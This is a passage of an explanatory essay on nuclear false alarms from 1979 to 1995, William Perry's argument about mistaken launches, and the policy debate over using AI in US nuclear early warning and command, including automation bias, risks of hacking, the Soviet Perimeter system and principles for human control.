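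June 1980 seems the more likely date for Gates's story. The number of missiles on the SAC screens that night rose from 200 to 2,020, much like the jump he describes. The Archive's 2020 posting also quotes Odom as saying of the June 3 conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

There is also some evidence against dating Brzezinski's call to November. According to a note to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev cited reports of that month's alarm and complained to Carter that neither Carter nor his defense secretary had been told about it. US officials had told reporters that the alarm was not urgent enough to notify senior people. The Archive thought this misleading because it believed Brzezinski had been on the telephone that night. If he received the call in June instead, the officials may have been telling the truth.

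These doubts hardly weaken Perry's argument, because both alarms happened. But his call and Brzezinski's should not count as close calls in addition to the two alarms.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. The computers produced false data, but people judged it correctly, and only people could order a response. An opinion piece on Warrior Maven uses their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, and stresses that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

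The senators' conclusion applies only to the June alarms. The senators were less confident about the future. They expected more false alerts, and they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had preceded it. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everybody knew the data were wrong.

The senators counted 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. Only four alarms in eighteen months escalated to a threat assessment conference. Two of these were the November test scenario and the June 3 chip failure. In the other two cases, the sensors had detected real objects.

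On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the radar had indicated "with high confidence" an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon had called Odom at 4 a.m. Under the rules, he wrote, its duty officer should have started a higher-level call to bring in Brzezinski and Brown. The officers considered doing so. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

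The March 1980 alarm came from several real missiles that the Soviet Union launched from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka.

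Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, treats the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any complex system. According to the Archive's summary of his book *The Limits of Safety*, he argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault. NORAD's practices support his argument, since it tested software on the computers it used for real warnings and checked its communication lines with messages that one bad chip could turn into a false warning of attack. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in November 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

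Sagan also argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Officers might then have launched the bombers, or gone further. Bruce Blair thought the option to launch under attack had weakened the safeguards. He wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, although they did not lead to alerts.

There was also a danger on the Soviet side. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert. A US defense official could not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

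Perry accepts that the officers judged the alarms correctly, but he thinks calm relations made the alarms easy to disbelieve, and that the same officer might have believed his screen during a crisis. The record supports this only in part. Wright says that low tension made officers skeptical in November 1979. By June 1980, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were much worse, yet officers still rejected the warning within minutes. They could see that the sensors had detected nothing, which was better evidence than the state of diplomacy.

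### The Soviet alarm of 1983

In the Soviet alarm that Perry often cites, the sensors themselves were wrong. He has dated it to 1982, but it happened on September 26, 1983. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames and reported the launch of one American ICBM, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center, suspected a false alarm. He waited for other evidence of an attack before reporting the warning to his superiors as real, and none came.

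Relations between the two countries were very bad that autumn, so Petrov's disbelief is evidence against the idea that officers dismiss warnings only in calm times. It also shows how much can depend on one person. Unlike the Americans in June 1980, he had no raw sensor data to show that the warning was false, because the satellites were the source of the error.

A Russian alarm did reach a president in January 1995, when relations with the United States were far better. A weather rocket launched off Norway looked on Russian radars like the start of an American attack. Boris Yeltsin said the alarm led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues.

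### How far to believe a warning

A simple formula expresses Perry's point about crises. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm. If a real attack always produces a warning, and both chances are small, the probability that a warning is real is roughly *a* / (*a* + *f*).

There were four threat assessment conferences in about 18 months, or one every 137 days, so *f* is 1/137. All four count as false alarms here because there was no attack, even though the missiles in March 1980 were real. The attack probabilities are invented for illustration.

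- **On an ordinary day**, suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million. A warning is then real about once in 73,000 times.
- **In a severe crisis**, suppose the chance rises to 1 in 100 a day, which adds up to about 26% over a month. The same warning is then real about 58% of the time.

In ordinary times, an officer who dismisses every warning will almost always be right. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. In a crisis, an officer using the same screen and computer has good reason to believe a warning.

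Making false alarms rarer does not remove this problem. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, about one every two and a half years, though he may have been counting only the more serious ones. At that rate, a warning in the same crisis would be real about 90% of the time, so officers would have even more reason to believe a false one.

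These percentages apply before anybody checks the sensors. Suppose the satellites and radars would all miss a real attack once in 1,000 times, and would always show nothing during a computer fault. If officers check the sensors during the crisis and find nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 58% to about 1 in 730. A check like the ones in November 1979 and June 1980 could therefore expose a computer fault even in a crisis, if the officers had time to make it and trusted the result.

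It would help much less if the satellites reported the attack, as they did in 1983. Officers would then have to wait for the ground radars, using up much of the president's decision time.

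## Whether hacking and automation make a mistaken launch more likely

In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. In the 2018 NPR interview that WHRO republished, Perry said that a war by mistake was probably more likely than during the Cold War, because a malicious individual or an unfriendly government might now hack into the warning system.

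In an earlier talk, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Secretary William Perry Talks at Google*, Perry said it took two days to find the cause of the false alarm that woke him. He concluded, "No matter how complex your systems are, they're always subject to human error."

*The Button* opens with a fictional scenario, summarized by Brown, that connects hacking with launch on warning. A cyberattack creates a false alarm, and the president "responds" to it. The hackers mislead the president without gaining control of any weapon, and the crews then obey a valid order. The real alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all began with accidents.

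Perry does not appear to have spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear warning, so the arguments about it come from other people. In September 2026 a California think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), named a new center after him and George Shultz. The center's work includes AI in nuclear command, but in his statement for the occasion Perry mentioned only that "the technologies threatening stability, and those capable of preserving it, keep changing".

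### AI in US nuclear warning today

Public accounts of how the United States uses AI in nuclear warning seem to contradict each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, states that AI is already part of early warning and signals processing. Three months later, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, wrote in *Arms Control Today* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, wrote that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any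 particular task in nuclear command (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*).

Part of the disagreement is probably about the word "AI". The Federation of American Scientists includes "classic" AI, meaning software that follows rules people wrote, such as software that combines warning data from several command centers. By that standard, the system that compared heat signatures with those of known Soviet missiles in 1979 might also count. Shanahan seems to have meant newer systems that learn patterns from data. The federation thought the United States was probably exploring these, but found it unclear whether anyone was considering generative AI, which produces text and images.

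Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that present warning systems are semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible missiles and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

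Much of the NC3 network is too old to run modern AI. In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists knew of no US guidance for judging proposals to add AI, and it saw the network's age as a chance to set rules before newer equipment arrives. In the defense act for 2025, Congress had set only a general policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards or the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision.

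### False data in the warning chain

In 1979 and 1980, officers could identify false alarms by checking the sensors, which kept working when the computers went wrong. An intruder who could corrupt the sensor data as well as the computers would defeat this check. Suppose that in a severe crisis the daily chance of a real attack is 1 in 100 and the daily chance of a false alarm is 1 in 137. If false alarms never appear on both satellites and radars, officers who see missiles on both can be sure that the attack is real. But if one false alarm in ten appears on both, about 7% of the warnings confirmed by both would be false. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million, nearly all such warnings would be false.

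The one-in-ten figure is invented and probably far too high, since corrupting two separate kinds of sensor would be much harder than corrupting a display. Russia also seems to have little reason to fake a Russian attack, since the American missiles launched in response would land on Russia. A terrorist group or a third country might have a motive, but would probably have less skill. An intruder who only wanted to spy could also set off an alarm by accident.

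AI could create more ways for false information to affect nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an attacker might tamper with the data a system learns from, or fool it with changes to its inputs that are too small for a person to notice. Shanahan is more concerned about the many ordinary military systems that feed information into nuclear decisions. An error in one of them could spread to others, and officials might not know that AI had shaped the report they were reading. He also worries that an enemy could fake recordings of political or military leaders during a crisis.

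Two former US officials are less worried. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said that scholars had perhaps focused "a little too much" on cyber vulnerabilities, given how limited the proposed uses of AI are. Chris McGuire, formerly of the State Department, pointed out that AI can also help identify fakes. Neither said how well the current network would resist an intruder, and outsiders have little way to judge.

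### Trusting the machine

Even if no one hacks the system, officers might accept a machine's assessment too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. According to the Federation of American Scientists, research has found that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to. People who rely on a machine for years may also lose the skill to work without it.

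Lin applies this to the false alarm of November 1979. He argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the test scenario for a real attack, because the scenario imitated the data one would produce. Somebody had to look beyond those data to see that the warning was false.

Whether Lin is right depends on what data the AI would have received. If it had received only the test data, it could not have detected the mistake. But the real radars and satellites were showing nothing, and an AI connected directly to them could have spotted the contradiction, perhaps faster than the officers did. The risk would come from an AI that reported a single confident conclusion and left officers unable to check the sensor data themselves.

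The Soviet alarm of 1983 is a harder test because the satellites themselves were wrong. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have shown Petrov's caution. Here, too, the answer depends on the design, since a program would have waited, as Petrov did, if it needed radar confirmation before reporting an attack, but not if it treated a satellite detection as enough.

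Accurate data can also mislead, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026). Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people respond to risk. He and Lin worry that AI will send leaders reports and interpretations faster than they can absorb them. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation.

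Slovic and Lin support their argument with a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed. Support was 31.6% for a strike expected to kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6%, in a separate group, for one expected to kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options together, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but 40% favored one strike or the other. Slovic and Lin conclude that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, and that more accurate information from AI would not correct this.

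The experiment is only weak evidence about false alarms because the participants were ordinary citizens choosing whether to use nuclear weapons first, with no AI, warning screen or deadline. It does suggest that the choice of options on a president's list matters, which is relevant if software helps to write the list.

### Minutes gained and minutes lost

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning hope faster analysis will give the president more time to decide. Vaddi thinks a few minutes could matter a great deal, and that an advanced AI model might combine the data faster and more accurately than people do. McGuire says AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve detection and early warning, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons stays with the president. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that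 the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, according to Shanahan.

AI could also expose false alarms sooner. Agahi describes systems that would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault. The second use fits the historical record, because equipment failures caused several known false alarms. A program that monitored the links between command posts in June 1980 might have detected that NORAD was sending out missile counts that did not come from any sensor.

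A system's ability to recognize a real attack is harder to test. Engineers have data from many missile tests, but no country has ever launched a large nuclear attack, so nobody can check a system against one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI often does badly in conditions that differ from its training data.

Leaders might also lose the time saved. Some participants in the federation's workshop thought that quick analysis would encourage leaders to decide quickly too, which would speed up a conflict. At a second meeting in February 2026, a panelist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because talks between governments take time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) contrasts this view with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which aims to bring AI into the military faster. In September 2026 Shanahan named faster decision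 cycles among the most serious AI risks in nuclear operations, along with AI's influence on what commanders believe (Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

Faster or lower-flying weapons might use up the time the software saves. A hypersonic glider, for example, flies lower than an ICBM's warhead for much of its route, so a ground radar detects it later. Officers who wanted radar confirmation of a satellite warning would wait longer for it.

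Better analysis cannot give a president more time than the missiles take to arrive. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways of gaining decision time, including changes in doctrine. Riding out an attack before retaliating would be one such change.

Perry's preference for riding out an attack depends on submarines surviving, but an enemy might use AI to find them by picking out their faint traces in large amounts of sensor data. McGuire is "profoundly worried" about this and does not think the United States can count on hiding its submarines over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent, and he expects countries to use AI to hide submarines as well as to find them. If McGuire is right, AI could weaken Perry's case for retiring the ICBMs even if it also made false alarms more dangerous.

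### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union partly automated its nuclear retaliation during the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". It was meant to ensure a response even if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, the leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If the system detected them and had lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

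On this description, Perimeter was not a system for launch on warning, because it waited for explosions. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who was sure of retaliation had less need to fire early. Winnefeld's delayed order relies on the same logic. The danger was a mistake after the leaders had switched the system on, when only its sensors and a few officers could keep a false reading from causing a launch.

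The United States has relied on people to pass a launch order down the chain of command. McGuire says the Russians automated because they did not trust their people to use the weapons and had a less professional military, while American commanders are confident that their crews would obey. He thinks an automatic American system would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

A few Americans disagree. The Federation of American Scientists cites *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*, a 2024 article by Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, who also defends launching under attack. But Lin wrote in 2025 that there had been no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch.

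### What human control covers

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on the issue in the Biden administration, would not call this an agreement, because it consists of matching sentences in each side's account of their meeting. It is not binding, and neither side can check whether the other complies.

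The statement with Xi is also narrower than earlier American policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The statement covers only the decision itself, so it does not restrict AI that detects missiles, assesses warnings or recommends targets.

A government could therefore keep its promise while machines did everything except make the decision. Lin imagines a chain in which AI processes the satellite and radar data and sends the national leader a confident recommendation, with no person in between. The leader would be only formally in control, because he or she would have no other information for questioning the recommendation. In June 1980, by contrast, officers could check the sensor data.

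Lin sets out five principles for using AI with nuclear weapons:

1. People should remain the most important part of nuclear command. Governments should promise "meaningful human control" and work out what people are supposed to do, because a person "in the loop" may only be approving a machine's advice.
2. The risk of AI depends on the weapons and plans it serves. Lin notes that removing the silo-based ICBMs would reduce the danger from false warnings, but he takes no position on whether to do it.
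3. Treaties to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely to work. Satellites can see missile silos, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running.
4. Each country can reduce the risks of its own AI. The safer uses are those where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the results, and they can check them against known facts.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by flagging signs that a person should not have access to nuclear weapons.

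Predicting when a missile part will wear out is a fairly safe use of AI by the tests in Lin's fourth principle, while assessing a missile warning is among the riskiest. A mistake in that assessment could start a war, officers have minutes to review the result, and they may not know for certain whether it was right until the warheads land or fail to arrive. A program that only warns officers of a faulty sensor is less risky, because technicians can inspect the sensor and officers can continue without the program if it breaks.

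The practical proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly follow this division. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, creating a special testing program for AI in nuclear systems, and preventing software approved for one job from gradually being used for more sensitive ones. Shanahan would require intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help shape nuclear options.

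Countries may be able to agree on some points even if Lin is right about verification. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more room for cooperation than other nuclear questions do. The paper comes from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute with no connection to William Perry. The institute has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept.
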